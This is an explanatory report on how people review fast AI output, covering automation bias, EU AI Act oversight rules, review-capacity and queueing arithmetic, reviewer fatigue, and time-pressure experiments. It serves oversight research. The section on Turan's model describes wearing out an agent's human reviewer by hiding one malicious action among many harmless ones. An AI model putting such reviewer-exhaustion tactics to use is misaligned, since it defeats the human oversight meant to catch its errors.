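# Human review of fast AI systems in campaigns, newsrooms, trading and content moderation

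## How AI output is reviewed and how reviewers fail

Human review of AI output means a person checks what an AI system has written, chosen or decided, and can stop it, change it or undo it. Political campaigns, newsrooms, trading firms and social media platforms use some version of it, and laws and company policies often rely on it as a safeguard. Airline pilots were supervising autopilots and automated checklists decades ago, long before today's AI, and most of the terms for how such supervision fails come from aviation. The pace has since changed, because a language model can write dozens of messages in the time a person needs to read one carefully.

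In a hypothetical but fairly ordinary case, a campaign uses an AI system to follow broadcasts and social media in the last weeks before an election. At 8:40 a.m. the system picks up a radio interview in which the opposing candidate promises to "look again" at a fuel subsidy. A minute or two later it has a transcript, forty versions of a reply, and an audience for each version (farmers, commuters, pensioners in two marginal districts). A staff member approves, edits or rejects the replies in a queue, and whatever she approves goes out as text messages and paid posts. If a reply misquotes the candidate, somebody has to withdraw it and perhaps apologise.

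A persuasion pipeline is a chain of steps like this, in which an AI system drafts, targets and sends messages meant to change what people think or do. Its stages are input, draft, check, release and correction. Here the input is the interview and its transcript. The draft is everything the system makes from them, including the choice of audience, so a reviewer who reads only the wording has left the audience unchecked. She also sees the draft much more easily than the input. If the transcript dropped a "not", the forty replies will read as smoothly as if the transcript were correct, and she can find the error only by listening to the interview.

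The same stages turn up in other trades under other names.

| Stage | Campaign | Newsroom | Trading desk | Moderation team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | An opponent's statement | Wire copy, a data release, a tip | Prices, orders, headlines, posts | A user's post, or a complaint about it |
| Draft | Replies and their audiences | An article, summary or headline | An order to buy or sell | A decision to keep, label or remove |
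| Check | A staff member works through the queue | An editor reads the copy | Software limits and warnings, a trader at a screen | A moderator looks at the post |
| Release | Messages reach voters | The piece goes live | The order reaches the exchange | The post stays up or disappears |
| Correction | Deletion, a follow-up message | A correction notice | Cancelling orders, trading out of the position | An appeal, then reinstatement |

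Trading desks aren't trying to persuade anyone, but this report includes them for two reasons. First, trading firms run software that reads headlines and posts and places orders based on them, so a false story that an editor misses can move a price before anyone corrects it. Second, when an automated trading system fails badly, regulators can reconstruct the episode from order records and publish what they find, including which warnings appeared and what people did about them. Campaign failures rarely leave that kind of record.

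### Where the reviewer stands

The staff member in the example must approve each reply before the system sends it, an arrangement known as a human in the loop. The campaign could instead let the system send replies directly while she watches them on a dashboard and can pause the system with a button, which is known as a human on the loop. Or she could audit a sample of the sent replies the next day.

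These arrangements differ in what happens if the reviewer does nothing, whether because she is away or because she is still on message eleven of forty. With a human in the loop, the messages wait, while with a human on the loop, they go out unless she notices a problem and pauses them in time. An audit cannot stop any particular message, but it gives her time to listen to the interview and may be the only way she would notice that the transcripts keep repeating the same error.

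Labels such as "in the loop" describe how the software works, and they can overstate how much a person reviews. If the queue has an "approve all" button and a deadline, a reviewer may read six of forty messages and still formally be in the loop for all of them. The number of items a reviewer can check in the time available can be calculated, but reviewers can also fail for psychological reasons, even when they have enough time.

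### Automation bias and complacency

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output, or its silence, over other available evidence. One of the two kinds of mistake it produces is the commission error, which is acting on a wrong automated recommendation. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) recounts the standard example, from a flight simulator study that Kathleen Mosier and colleagues published in 1992. During a simulated engine fire, an automated checklist recommended shutting down the engine that was not burning. Three quarters of the pilots did so, although other cockpit indicators contradicted the advice, compared with a quarter of those who used a traditional checklist.

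An omission error occurs when a reviewer misses a problem because the automated system did not flag it. Jovchevski and colleagues give the example of a pilot on autopilot whose aircraft drifts off its planned altitude. No alert sounds, so the pilot does nothing, even though the altimeter reading plainly differs from the flight plan. In content moderation, the equivalent is missing a harmful post because the classifier scored it as harmless. The post may never reach a moderator, which makes omission errors harder to count than commission errors.

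Complacency, a related failure, means checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants. A moderator who has agreed with the classifier two thousand times in a row might check only one post in fifty, when its known error rate would justify checking one in ten. He is complacent even in a week when the classifier makes no errors, because complacency describes how he checks, though it does harm only when there is an error to miss.

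Researchers have disagreed since the aviation work of the 1990s about why people behave this way. In 1998 Mosier and her colleagues described automation bias as the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Linda Skitka, Mosier and a colleague developed this idea in 2000, arguing that people rely on automated cues instead of looking for themselves because it saves mental effort, even if they don't think the machine is especially wise. In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey traced both automation bias and complacency to overtrust, meaning more confidence in a system than its record justifies.

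These accounts suggest different remedies. If the problem is effort, a campaign should put the audio clip next to the draft so that checking takes a few seconds. If the problem is trust, it should show the staff member how often the system has been wrong. In Skitka's earlier work, as Jovchevski and colleagues report it, belief in the superiority of computers strongly predicted compliance with bad advice, but the contradicting information in that study was easy to obtain. Skitka thought that once information becomes harder to obtain, attention and effort matter far more than belief. Fast pipelines make information harder to obtain in this sense, because every look at the source leaves less time for the next item. The effort account therefore probably deserves more weight here, though this extrapolates from studies of much slower work.

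Parasuraman and Manzey found that automation bias tends to grow when a system recommends a specific action rather than only supporting analysis, and when it doesn't show users how confident it is in each case. A queue of finished messages with an approve button has the first feature, and will have the second unless it is designed to show the system's confidence in each message. Parasuraman and Manzey also listed workload, time constraints and how an organisation assigns accountability as influences. Experience does not reliably protect against the bias. In one study, less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow wrong AI advice on mammograms, but in another, experienced pilots made more omission errors. People can also make the opposite mistake, known as algorithm aversion, and reject a system that outperforms them after seeing it make one error.

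Jovchevski and colleagues, philosophers and engineers at Delft University of Technology, use the older research to draw their own distinction between weak and strong automation bias. In the weak form, a person follows the system without consulting contrary evidence that is readily at hand. In the strong form, the person knows of the contrary evidence and follows the system anyway. The staff member who approves the misquotation without opening the transcript shows the weak form. She shows the strong form if she opens it, sees that the words don't match, and still approves the reply because the system is usually right. The researchers regard the weak form as a kind of negligence, close to complacency, and the strong form as deference, in which the operator has given up her own judgement to the machine.

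A real case from the 2003 Iraq War seems to fit the strong form. The US Army's Patriot missile system mistakenly shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Investigators later found that the operators had accepted the system's threat classification even though they had seen that it was unreliable.

Software can log whether a reviewer opened the source, so an organisation can look for the weak form in its own records. The strong form is harder to find this way because its log looks like that of a careful review.

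Jovchevski and colleagues count an error as automation bias only if the person had contrary evidence and could have used it. They therefore exclude errors that people make under an unreasonable workload or without time to verify anything. Their example is Lavender, an AI system that the Israeli military used in Gaza to produce lists of potential targets. Analysts reportedly approved targets after as little as a few seconds each. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that if the analysts had no time to verify the targets, the resulting deaths were not a product of automation bias and are better described as a result of "wrongful use" or malicious misuse of the system.

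Parasuraman and Manzey list time pressure among the influences on automation bias. But when reviewers have far too little time, "bias" is the wrong word, and the fault lies with whoever set the pace. Employers and reviewers will often disagree about when that point is reached, since an employer will tend to see carelessness where the reviewer sees an impossible quota.

### What the EU AI Act requires

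The European Union has put some of this psychology into legislation. Its AI Act, a 2024 regulation, sorts AI systems by the risk they pose, and Article 14 covers human oversight of those in the high-risk class. Under the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider (the company that develops the system) must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider must also supply it to the deployer (the organisation that uses it) in a form that enables the overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do the following:

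- understand its capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of the tendency to rely or over-rely on its output, which the article names as automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse what it produces;
- intervene, or halt it with a stop button or something similar.

Article 14 does not specify whether an organisation should put a person in the loop, which suits the override, or on the loop, which suits the stop button. It also sets no minimum time per decision or maximum number of items per reviewer. Oversight measures must be commensurate with the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. A lawyer could argue that "context" includes the pace of work, but this is not explicit. The wording on automation bias is also narrower than the research. It refers to over-reliance on "output", which describes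 commission errors well enough but fits omission errors less naturally, because in those the person relies on the absence of output. The duty to enable monitoring for anomalies may partly cover omission errors.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, find the Act's reference to automation bias odd. To their knowledge, this is the first provision of EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly. Automation bias is also the only cognitive bias the Act names, though overseers are presumably subject to others, and the legislative history doesn't explain the choice. The European Parliament had warned at an earlier stage that a human in the loop is not always a feasible corrective, but the final recitals omit that warning.

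Laux and Ruschemeier's main criticism is that the division of responsibility does not match the known causes of automation bias, which include both design and context. The provider has the duty to enable awareness of the bias, but the bias occurs at the deployer, where somebody decides how many people review the queue, how long they get and what happens to a reviewer who holds things up. Article 26 does require the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary skills and competence. In the campaign example, the vendor could satisfy much of its duty with a training page and a notice above the queue warning against over-reliance, but the campaign manager who wants all forty replies out by nine o'clock has more influence on how carefully anyone reads them.

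Enforcement would also be hard, because to prove that automation bias affected a decision, a regulator would need some idea of what the unbiased decision would have been. For many decisions, Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that anyone could establish this. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to costly empirical evaluations of whether the oversight works. A checklist can confirm that a system has a stop button, but only an empirical evaluation would show whether anyone presses it in time.

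These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation, postponed them shortly before that date. Articles 14 and 26 will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, which include election tools, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as lifts or medical devices. A system already on the market before the relevant date is generally exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

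Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. Laux and Ruschemeier had hoped those standards would refer to current research on automation bias. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one standard as published, on quality management, and the others as still in development.

Even in 2028, much of the review in the table above will fall outside Article 14. The list of stand-alone high-risk uses covers eight areas, including employment, law enforcement and democratic processes, but not journalism, securities trading or content moderation. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) classify some campaign systems as high-risk, including software that targets political ads and chatbots that a party builds to win voters over. They exclude software that drafts slogans and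 messages for a party to review and deliver, because it only helps to prepare campaign material. In *Intentionality Unlocked*, EPD, a European democracy organisation, expects the final guidelines by the end of 2026 and asks for a wider scope that includes both voter analytics that feed into targeting, and moderation systems tuned to promote or suppress electoral content.

The exclusion for drafting tools is hard to reconcile with the rest of the draft. Elsewhere, the European Commission says that human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk, and that a provider cannot avoid that classification simply by adding a person. Yet in the drafting example, the party's own review is the only check before the text reaches voters, and Article 14 sets no standard for that review because the tool is not classed as high-risk. The system in the opening example would probably be high-risk,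 since it also picks the audiences and the guidelines assess linked components as a whole. If a campaign bought only the drafting part and chose its audiences by hand, the same staff member could be reading the same forty replies against the same deadline, but Article 14 would not apply.

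## The arithmetic of review capacity

Suppose the campaign staff member needs four minutes to check a draft properly: she finds the passage in the interview, listens to it, compares it with the reply and looks at the audience. She can then check 15 drafts an hour, and telling her to be careful will not make it 16. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes this kind of limit as an inequality:

V × L ≤ C

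V is the number of items that arrive in a period, L is the reviewer time each item needs at the depth the task requires, and C is the reviewer time available. If each draft takes four minutes to review and one reviewer has 60 minutes an hour, then V × L is 48 minutes at 12 drafts an hour, which is within C, but 240 minutes at 60 drafts an hour, which is four times C.

Both L and C are less certain than they seem. C is usually below 60 minutes because people take breaks, answer the phone and get tired. L covers more than judging whether a claim is true. The reviewer must first decide whether a passage is a factual claim, an inference or an opinion, because each calls for a different test. She may also have to write up a rejection afterwards. Naito expects better AI to reduce only the time spent judging, largely because people check less when errors are rare.

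### Waiting begins before the limit

A target of 15 drafts an hour isn't safe for a campaign, because drafts arrive unevenly. A radio interview produces a burst of them while the reviewer is busy, and she can't use the quiet half hour before it to get ahead because those drafts haven't been written yet.

Queueing theory has a standard formula for the average wait when items arrive at random and one person handles them. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, build their model of AI-assisted work on it:

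average wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × average review time

Here ρ is the share of time the reviewer is busy, and c² measures how much review times vary (their variance divided by the square of their mean). In the simplest textbook case, with many short reviews and a few long ones, c² equals 1 and the middle term drops out. At 12 drafts an hour the reviewer is busy 80% of the time, so the average wait is 0.8/0.2 × 4, or 16 minutes. The average wait rises to 56 minutes at 14 drafts an hour and 116 minutes at 14.5. At 15 the wait has no finite average, even though V × L still equals C.

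These are long-run averages, and if the queue starts empty in the morning, the average wait would take far longer than a working day to reach 116 minutes. The waits would also be half as long if every review took exactly four minutes. But the formula assumes that arrivals are independent, and news tends to come in clusters, which lengthens the waits.

Adding reviewers to a shared queue can shorten waits even if each reviewer stays just as busy. Five reviewers sharing a queue of 60 drafts an hour would each be busy 80% of the time, the same as one reviewer handling 12 an hour. But the average wait would be a little over two minutes instead of 16, because each draft goes to whoever is free first. An organisation that will pay for five reviewers can therefore review 60 drafts an hour carefully.

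### What gives way

If the system produces 60 drafts an hour and the campaign still has one reviewer, drafts must wait, get less time each, or go unreviewed.

If drafts wait for review, the reviewer keeps her four minutes per draft and the backlog grows by 45 an hour. After a four-hour morning, she has 180 drafts waiting, or 12 hours of work. Few faulty drafts get past her, but the replies reach voters after the story has moved on. With a human on the loop, voters would already be reading the unchecked messages in the backlog.

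She could instead keep up by giving each draft less time, but she would have only one minute for each. How many errors she would miss depends on how quickly she finds them. The calculation below assumes that 2% of drafts are faulty and that she detects a faulty draft within t minutes with probability 0.9(1 − e^(−t/2)). Under this formula, most of her detections come early, and she would miss one faulty draft in ten however long she looked. The formula isn't based on measurements, though experiments on time pressure test whether people really lose accuracy when rushed.

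Her detection rate is then 78% at four minutes per draft and 35% at one minute. At 12 drafts an hour, she misses about 0.05 faulty drafts an hour, or one every 19 hours. At 60 an hour, she misses 0.78, or one every 77 minutes. Missed errors rise roughly fifteenfold because there are five times as many faulty drafts and she is about three times as likely to miss each one. To return to the earlier rate of misses while still reviewing 60 drafts an hour, the campaign would need an AI system that made errors in about 0.14% of drafts instead of 2%.

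The third possibility is that she checks 15 drafts an hour properly and the other 45 go out unread.

| Arrangement | Faulty drafts caught per hour | Faulty drafts missed per hour | Other effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 drafts an hour, 4 minutes each | 0.19 | 0.05 | Average wait of 16 minutes |
| 60 an hour, the excess waits | 0.23 | 0.07 | Backlog grows by 45 an hour |
| 60 an hour, 1 minute each | 0.42 | 0.78 | She is busy every minute |
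| 60 an hour, 45 skip review | 0.23 | 0.97 | Most drafts get no check |

Spending one minute on each of the 60 drafts catches more faulty ones than spending four minutes on each of 15 chosen at random, but only because the assumed curve makes the first minute the most productive. If the reviewer needed that minute just to find the audio clip, the one-minute reviews would catch nothing and skipping would be the better choice. Skipping would also be better if someone could pick out the 15 riskiest drafts and those contained more than about 46% of the faulty ones. An organisation could find out whether shorter or longer reviews would work better for it by planting known errors in the queue and counting how many its reviewers catch at different speeds.

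Software companies already face this problem and seem to combine several responses. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studies a firm that had ordered its developers to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes rose to 3.1 times their earlier number, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, and approvals without comments roughly doubled. Late in the study, the firm also began sending changes through AI review and automatic approval. The share of changes that developers later reverted did not rise, which is evidence against a simple collapse in quality. That result may not carry over to newsrooms, because code usually comes with automated tests, which don't exist for errors such as misquoting a politician.

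Some work in open-source AI projects on the code-sharing site GitHub gets no human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of proposed changes that showed no trace of AI. For "fleet operators", who are heavily automated contributors, the share fell below 30%. Their share was already only about 50% in early 2024, before AI agents were in use, so agents cannot account for the whole gap between the two groups.

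Automatic checks can take over part of the load. Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, an economics paper on which human tasks survive automation, gives a formula for the share of checking that still gets done:

share checked = m + (1 − m) × (reviewer time available ÷ reviewer time needed)

In the formula, which applies once reviewers are overloaded, m is the part of the checking that a machine can do at any volume. If software does a fifth of the checking on campaign drafts, such as comparing names and dates with a database, and the rest takes one reviewer four minutes a draft, the share checked is 60% at 30 drafts an hour and 40% at 60. A larger m makes the share fall less as volume rises, and if m is 1 it doesn't fall.

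An AI reviewer could in principle raise m, though someone then has to decide how far to trust it. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), based on a survey and interviews with developers, found no evidence that using AI for review removes the difficulty with volume. The survey evidence is only correlational, and the interviews suggest that teams that already have too much to review may be the ones that turn to AI reviewers.

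### When review becomes nominal

*Flow-by-Flow* concerns institutions such as patent offices, courts and scientific journals, where errors can do serious harm and no mechanical test can establish that a submission is correct. Naito also assumes that a person or organisation remains accountable for errors, that review capacity grows slowly, and that anyone can submit, so nothing ties the volume of submissions to what reviewers can handle. Under those conditions, review becomes nominal once V × L stays above C. Reviewers keep approving submissions at the usual rate but no longer scrutinise them, and to outsiders the institution seems to be working.

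Naito cites a 2017 study of patent examiners as evidence of the link between time and quality. When a promotion left examiners with fewer hours per application, they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

The assumption about open submission fits social media platforms well but campaigns poorly, since a campaign owns its pipeline and could immediately slow it to 12 drafts an hour. If its review becomes nominal, someone there has chosen volume over careful review. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) offers a possible reason: releasing unverified work becomes increasingly tempting as computing power lowers the cost of automating a task and the scarcity of experts raises the cost of verifying the result.

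Naito argues that managers may not notice the damage and correct course, because the organisation's feedback responds to the errors reviewers catch, while the harm comes from the errors they miss. If each of V items has probability p of being faulty and reviewers detect faulty items at rate d, they catch V × p × d errors and miss V × p × (1 − d).

In the campaign example, moving from 12 drafts an hour to 60 raises the errors caught from 0.19 to 0.42 an hour, which might look like more vigilant review. But rejections fall from 1.6% to 0.7% of all drafts, and a manager could easily conclude that the AI system has improved when its error rate has not changed. *The Supervision Paradox* (Naito, 2026), an earlier and purely conceptual paper, argues that quality indicators can look stable or improve in this way while errors accumulate, until one error causes visible harm and people go back and find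 the rest.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) suggest treating a fall in review time with constant approval rates as a practical warning sign. The example fits this pattern closely, since time per draft drops by three quarters while the approval rate moves only from 98.4% to 99.3%.

The argument about feedback is too strong for some errors. A misquoted candidate will complain, probably within hours, whatever the campaign's own figures show. The argument holds up better for a misleading claim sent only to a few thousand pensioners who never heard the interview.

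Naito also calculates how long extra capacity delays overload. If the load grows by 30% a year and capacity stays flat, doubling the number of reviewers postpones overload by 2.6 years. Even if capacity grows by a fixed amount each year, compound growth in the load eventually overtakes it. Overload can be prevented for good only if the load grows more slowly or capacity grows at the same rate, and Naito doubts that the supply of trained reviewers can grow that fast.

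At least one institution has kept its review capacity in step with volume for several years. Gan reports that the number of papers reviewed for ICLR, a large machine learning conference, rose from 1,565 in 2019 to 19,474 in 2026, while the number of reviews per paper rose from three to about four and stayed there. The conference could do this partly because authors can also review, and from 2025 it required every submission to have an author registered as a reviewer. There are some signs of strain. The average review shrank from 507 words in 2022 to 439 in 2026, and reviewers' confidence in their own judgements fell from 3.77 to 3.62 on a five-point scale, with most of the drop coming by 2023. Neither figure is good evidence of whether reviewers missed more errors, and Gan does not treat the case as a causal test. Still, it shows that capacity can keep up when each new submission brings a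 potential reviewer with it, which AI-written campaign messages do not.

Naito proposes capping reviewers' hours and letting excess submissions wait in a visible queue. The design also limits how much each person can submit and adds a cost for unusually long or complex submissions. The cap protects the depth of review but does not limit how long submissions wait. If demand keeps growing, the institution has to accept a shrinking share of submissions or let the backlog grow without end. In simulations, the full design postponed overload by a median of three years compared with hiring alone, but it usually lost that advantage if submitters learned to evade the complexity measure within about six years.

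Naito calls V × L ≤ C an "uncalibrated hypothesis" and collected no data from reviewers. The inequality is hard to dispute as arithmetic, but researchers still need to test how reviewers behave when the load (V × L) exceeds their capacity (C), including how large the excess must be, and how long it must last, before they stop reading.

### The rising price of a minute

Bartolucci, a computer scientist at University College London, and Vivo, a mathematician at King's College London, model how a sensible reviewer would handle a congested queue. She glances at each AI draft, estimates the chance that it contains an error, and then decides how long to spend on it. She weighs the harm from errors she misses against the delay her checking causes for the rest of the queue. As in the campaign example, her chance of missing an error falls exponentially with the time she spends.

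Spending longer on each draft adds much more delay when drafts arrive faster. If the staff member spends an extra 15 seconds on every draft at 12 drafts an hour, the average wait rises from 16 minutes to 24. At 14 an hour, the long-run average rises from 56 minutes to more than eight hours. The extra time would catch the same number of errors per hundred drafts in both cases.

From this trade-off Bartolucci and Vivo derive a threshold. The reviewer should check a draft only if its probability of error exceeds

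θ/(κ × K)

where θ is the cost of a minute of her time to the rest of the queue, κ is how fast checking finds errors, and K is the cost of an error that escapes. (This part of the model assumes that enough checking would find any error.) Take κ as 0.5 per minute, as in the example, and suppose that an escaped error is as bad as 200 minutes of delay. When a minute of checking costs the other drafts one minute of delay, she should check every draft with more than a 1% chance of error. When it costs them five minutes, the threshold is 5%, and the average draft, with its 2% risk, goes out after a glance.

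The threshold for checking a draft can rise just when risky drafts become more common. In one of the paper's numerical examples, the reviewer has more of these drafts to check, so the queue grows and her time becomes scarcer. The threshold climbs from about 11% to 33%, and she passes drafts with a 30% chance of error that she would have checked in a calmer period. Bartolucci and Vivo chose the parameters behind these figures for illustration.

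In this model, a reviewer passes a draft without opening the transcript because other drafts are waiting, not because she is lazy or too trusting. Her log looks the same as that of someone with the weak form of automation bias. Showing her how often the system errs would help her estimate risk but would not shorten the queue.

Errors that get past review can also come back to the same team as extra work. In another simulated case, AI assistance cut the average human time per task from 60 minutes to 51, including later repairs, but the repairs made that time much less predictable. With one task arriving every two hours, the formula gives an average wait of about 42 minutes with AI and 33 without it. AI shortened the wait only once arrivals exceeded about three tasks every four hours, when the all-human team was close to overload. A campaign that measured only the time per draft would miss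 the longer wait, especially if someone else handled the repairs.

The model has not been calibrated on real workflows or tested on reviewers. Its weakest assumption may be that reviewers can judge risk at a glance. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which people took fluent writing, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy, and a reviewer who does that will pass polished errors at any threshold. The model also assumes that errors are accidental. In content moderation, people who want to break the rules can learn what gets little scrutiny and stay just below the threshold, so Bartolucci and Vivo suggest making some checks random.

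### When asking more often makes things worse

Each extra check takes time, and it may also make the next check less reliable. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models a person supervising an AI agent, a system that carries out a task in many steps and takes actions itself. A guard program scores the risk of each proposed action, such as deleting a folder or publishing code, from 0 to 100. Actions below a cut-off go ahead automatically, and the guard refers the rest to the person.

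Turan assumes that the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a certain number of reviews, called the capacity, and then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%. Turan simulated this reviewer on 125 actions, most of them deliberately hard to classify. With a capacity of 25 reviews, the best policy was to refer 64% of the actions, which let through 42% of the dangerous ones, compared with 57% when the guard referred everything. With a capacity of 50, the best policy was to refer 72%, which let through 22% of the dangerous actions, compared with 39% under full referral.

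We can apply the same fatigue rule to the campaign, setting aside the detection curve used earlier. The staff member has 60 drafts to review in one sitting and a capacity of 25. If she reviews all of them in random order, she catches about 80% of the faulty ones, because her reliability falls to around 30% by the end. Now suppose the software can pick out the riskier half, and that half contains 90% of the faulty drafts. If she reviews only those 30, she tires much less and catches about 89% of all the faults. If the riskier half contained only 80% of the faults, the two policies would perform about equally well. Reviewing less therefore helps only when the software ranks risk well, and on Turan's hard cases the guard ranked it poorly.

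The model also implies that an adversary can attack a reviewer by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones and waiting for the person to tire. The simulated attack succeeded 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions when the guard referred 88% of routine actions to the reviewer. When the guard referred 26%, the attack began to succeed only after about 100 harmless actions.

Turan acknowledges that the main result follows directly from the assumed fatigue. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes when fresh and never takes a break. One person labelled the actions, and Turan measured disagreement among language models playing cautious, pragmatic and strict reviewers. The percentages therefore mean little outside the simulation.

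The idea that the system itself can wear out its reviewer comes from *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026). Zhang and colleagues trained an AI system to decide which images to classify itself and which to pass to a human expert. The expert's accuracy improves during a short warm-up, then declines along an S-shaped curve and recovers overnight. A system that took these changes into account was more accurate than ones that assumed the expert's accuracy was constant. They based the shape of the curve on psychological research, but their expert was simulated too.

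The shape of the fatigue curve matters for anyone setting a quota. If accuracy drops sharply after 25 reviews, a short break or a second reviewer at that point could help more than a better guard, whereas with a slow decline over several hours the exact number of referrals would hardly matter. Mitchell and colleagues, citing earlier work, describe approval fatigue among users of AI agents, who stop looking closely at what they approve, but this does not show how fast it sets in. Turan knew of no fatigue curve measured on people reviewing an agent's actions and proposed a human study as the next step.

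## Experiments on automation bias under time pressure

All the capacity models include an assumption about how much time pressure worsens people's checking. Psychologists and computer scientists have tried to measure this effect, usually by giving volunteers a task, an AI suggestion that is sometimes wrong, and a countdown. Rushed people relied more on the AI in most of these experiments but less in a few, and where they relied on it more, they did not always accept more of its mistakes. The results disagree partly because researchers use "reliance" for different quantities, but some of the disagreement is real.

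### How researchers measure it

Suppose a reviewer answers 100 yes-or-no questions alone, then answers them again after seeing an AI's answers. The AI gets 20 wrong. Of those 20, the reviewer first got 12 right and 8 wrong. On her second try, she switches to the AI's wrong answer on 3 of the 12 and keeps her own wrong answer on all 8, because the AI gave the same answer.

The strictest measure counts only the times a person abandons a correct first judgment to follow wrong advice. She did this three times, which is 3% of all her answers but 25% of the 12 cases in which she was right at first and the AI was wrong. A broader measure, often called overreliance, is how often her final answer matches the AI's when the AI is wrong. This happened in 11 of 20 cases, or 55%, including eight questions she would have got wrong without the AI. The reported rate of automation bias could therefore be 3%,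 25% or 55% for the same set of answers.

When the answer is a number, researchers can also measure how far a person moves toward the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If she first estimates that 20% of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells, the AI says 40%, and she settles on 30%, the weight is 0.5. It would be 0 if she ignored the AI and 1 if she copied it. Some researchers use a version that stays between 0 and 1. It divides the size of her move by the sum of that move and the remaining distance to the AI's estimate. This also gives 0.5 here, but if she moved away from the AI, down to 10%, it would give 0.25, as if she had followed the AI a little, while the ordinary formula would give −0.5.

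A high weight is not a mistake in itself. If the AI is right, she should move toward it.

### What people do when rushed

Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) ran one of the few experiments with working experts, reported in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*. They asked 28 pathology staff, most with more than 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the same staff judged the images again with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each session, half of the images had a ten-second countdown. The AI was a working model, accurate on about half of the images and far off on many of the others. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true percentage, 25% being the minimum for direct DNA sequencing.

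*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses this experiment, and *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) appears to use the experiment too, since that paper has the same 560 estimates. The three papers therefore count as one piece of evidence.

In 38 of the 560 AI-assisted estimates, or about 7%, someone whose estimate without the AI had been on the right side of 25% switched to the wrong side, in agreement with the AI. The rate must be higher among cases where the AI could have misled someone, because the 560 also include cases where the AI was right or the person was already wrong. In another 29 cases, someone switched from a wrong answer to the AI's right one.

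There were 19 harmful reversals with the countdown and 19 without it. The rushed ones ended up an average of 28 percentage points from the truth, compared with 19 for the others, and Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe. But with only 19 cases on each side and widely varying errors, that gap could easily be chance. There is stronger evidence that time pressure increased reliance. On the 0-to-1 version of the measure, the average rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under time pressure (0.49 to 0.55 in the 2024 analysis), and the increase was statistically significant in both papers.

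Even this result has a weakness, because nobody repeated the task without the AI. Estimates of tumour percentage are known to vary a lot, so some people would probably have crossed the 25% line on a second look anyway. If estimates vary more under time pressure, that would also raise the reliance score. The AI still helped on the whole. Experts who used it under time pressure missed the true percentage by 12.2 points on average, compared with 13.6 points when they worked alone with no countdown.

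In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) found a larger effect among online volunteers. Each volunteer prescribed medicines to sick aliens by applying rules to a list of symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine in 60% of cases, a second-best one in 20% and a wrong one in 20%. Some volunteers saw this advice with the puzzle, while others saw it only after giving their own answer. The time pressure came from a clock for the whole session and a recommended 60 seconds per alien, which people could exceed.

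In the main experiment, with 316 volunteers, those who saw the advice first followed 41% of the wrong or second-best advice without timers and 59% with them. For those who answered first, the figure rose only from 36% to 44%. So among people who saw the advice first, the share of poor advice they resisted fell from 59% to 41%, while their average time per puzzle fell from 76 seconds to 41. The invented detection curve in the campaign example falls from 78% to 59% for the same proportional cut in time, a slightly smaller loss in relative terms. Two speeds are too few to establish the shape of a real curve, but the invented one does not look absurdly pessimistic beside these results.

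With AI, the volunteers' overall scores fell only slightly, from 0.77 to 0.74 out of 1, because the AI was usually right and relying on it also produced correct answers. Without AI, scores fell from 0.66 to 0.51. Overall accuracy therefore did not show the change in how people handled the AI's mistakes.

An earlier experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, with 159 volunteers, found no significant rise in overreliance under time pressure. Each person alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers, and people who had worked with a timer kept working fast after it was removed. The researchers ran the second experiment to avoid this carryover, but the effect is also interesting because, if it lasts longer than a few minutes, a reviewer who skims through a busy morning might keep skimming in a quiet afternoon.

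People can rely more on an automated system without accepting more of its errors. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 people pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds and asked whether both photos were of the same person. Participants gave a first answer, saw the verdict of a simulated facial recognition system that they knew was right 92.3% of the time, and then gave a final answer. They changed their answers on 17.7% of pairs shown for two seconds and 14.8% of pairs shown for ten. The system also improved their accuracy most when they had only two seconds.

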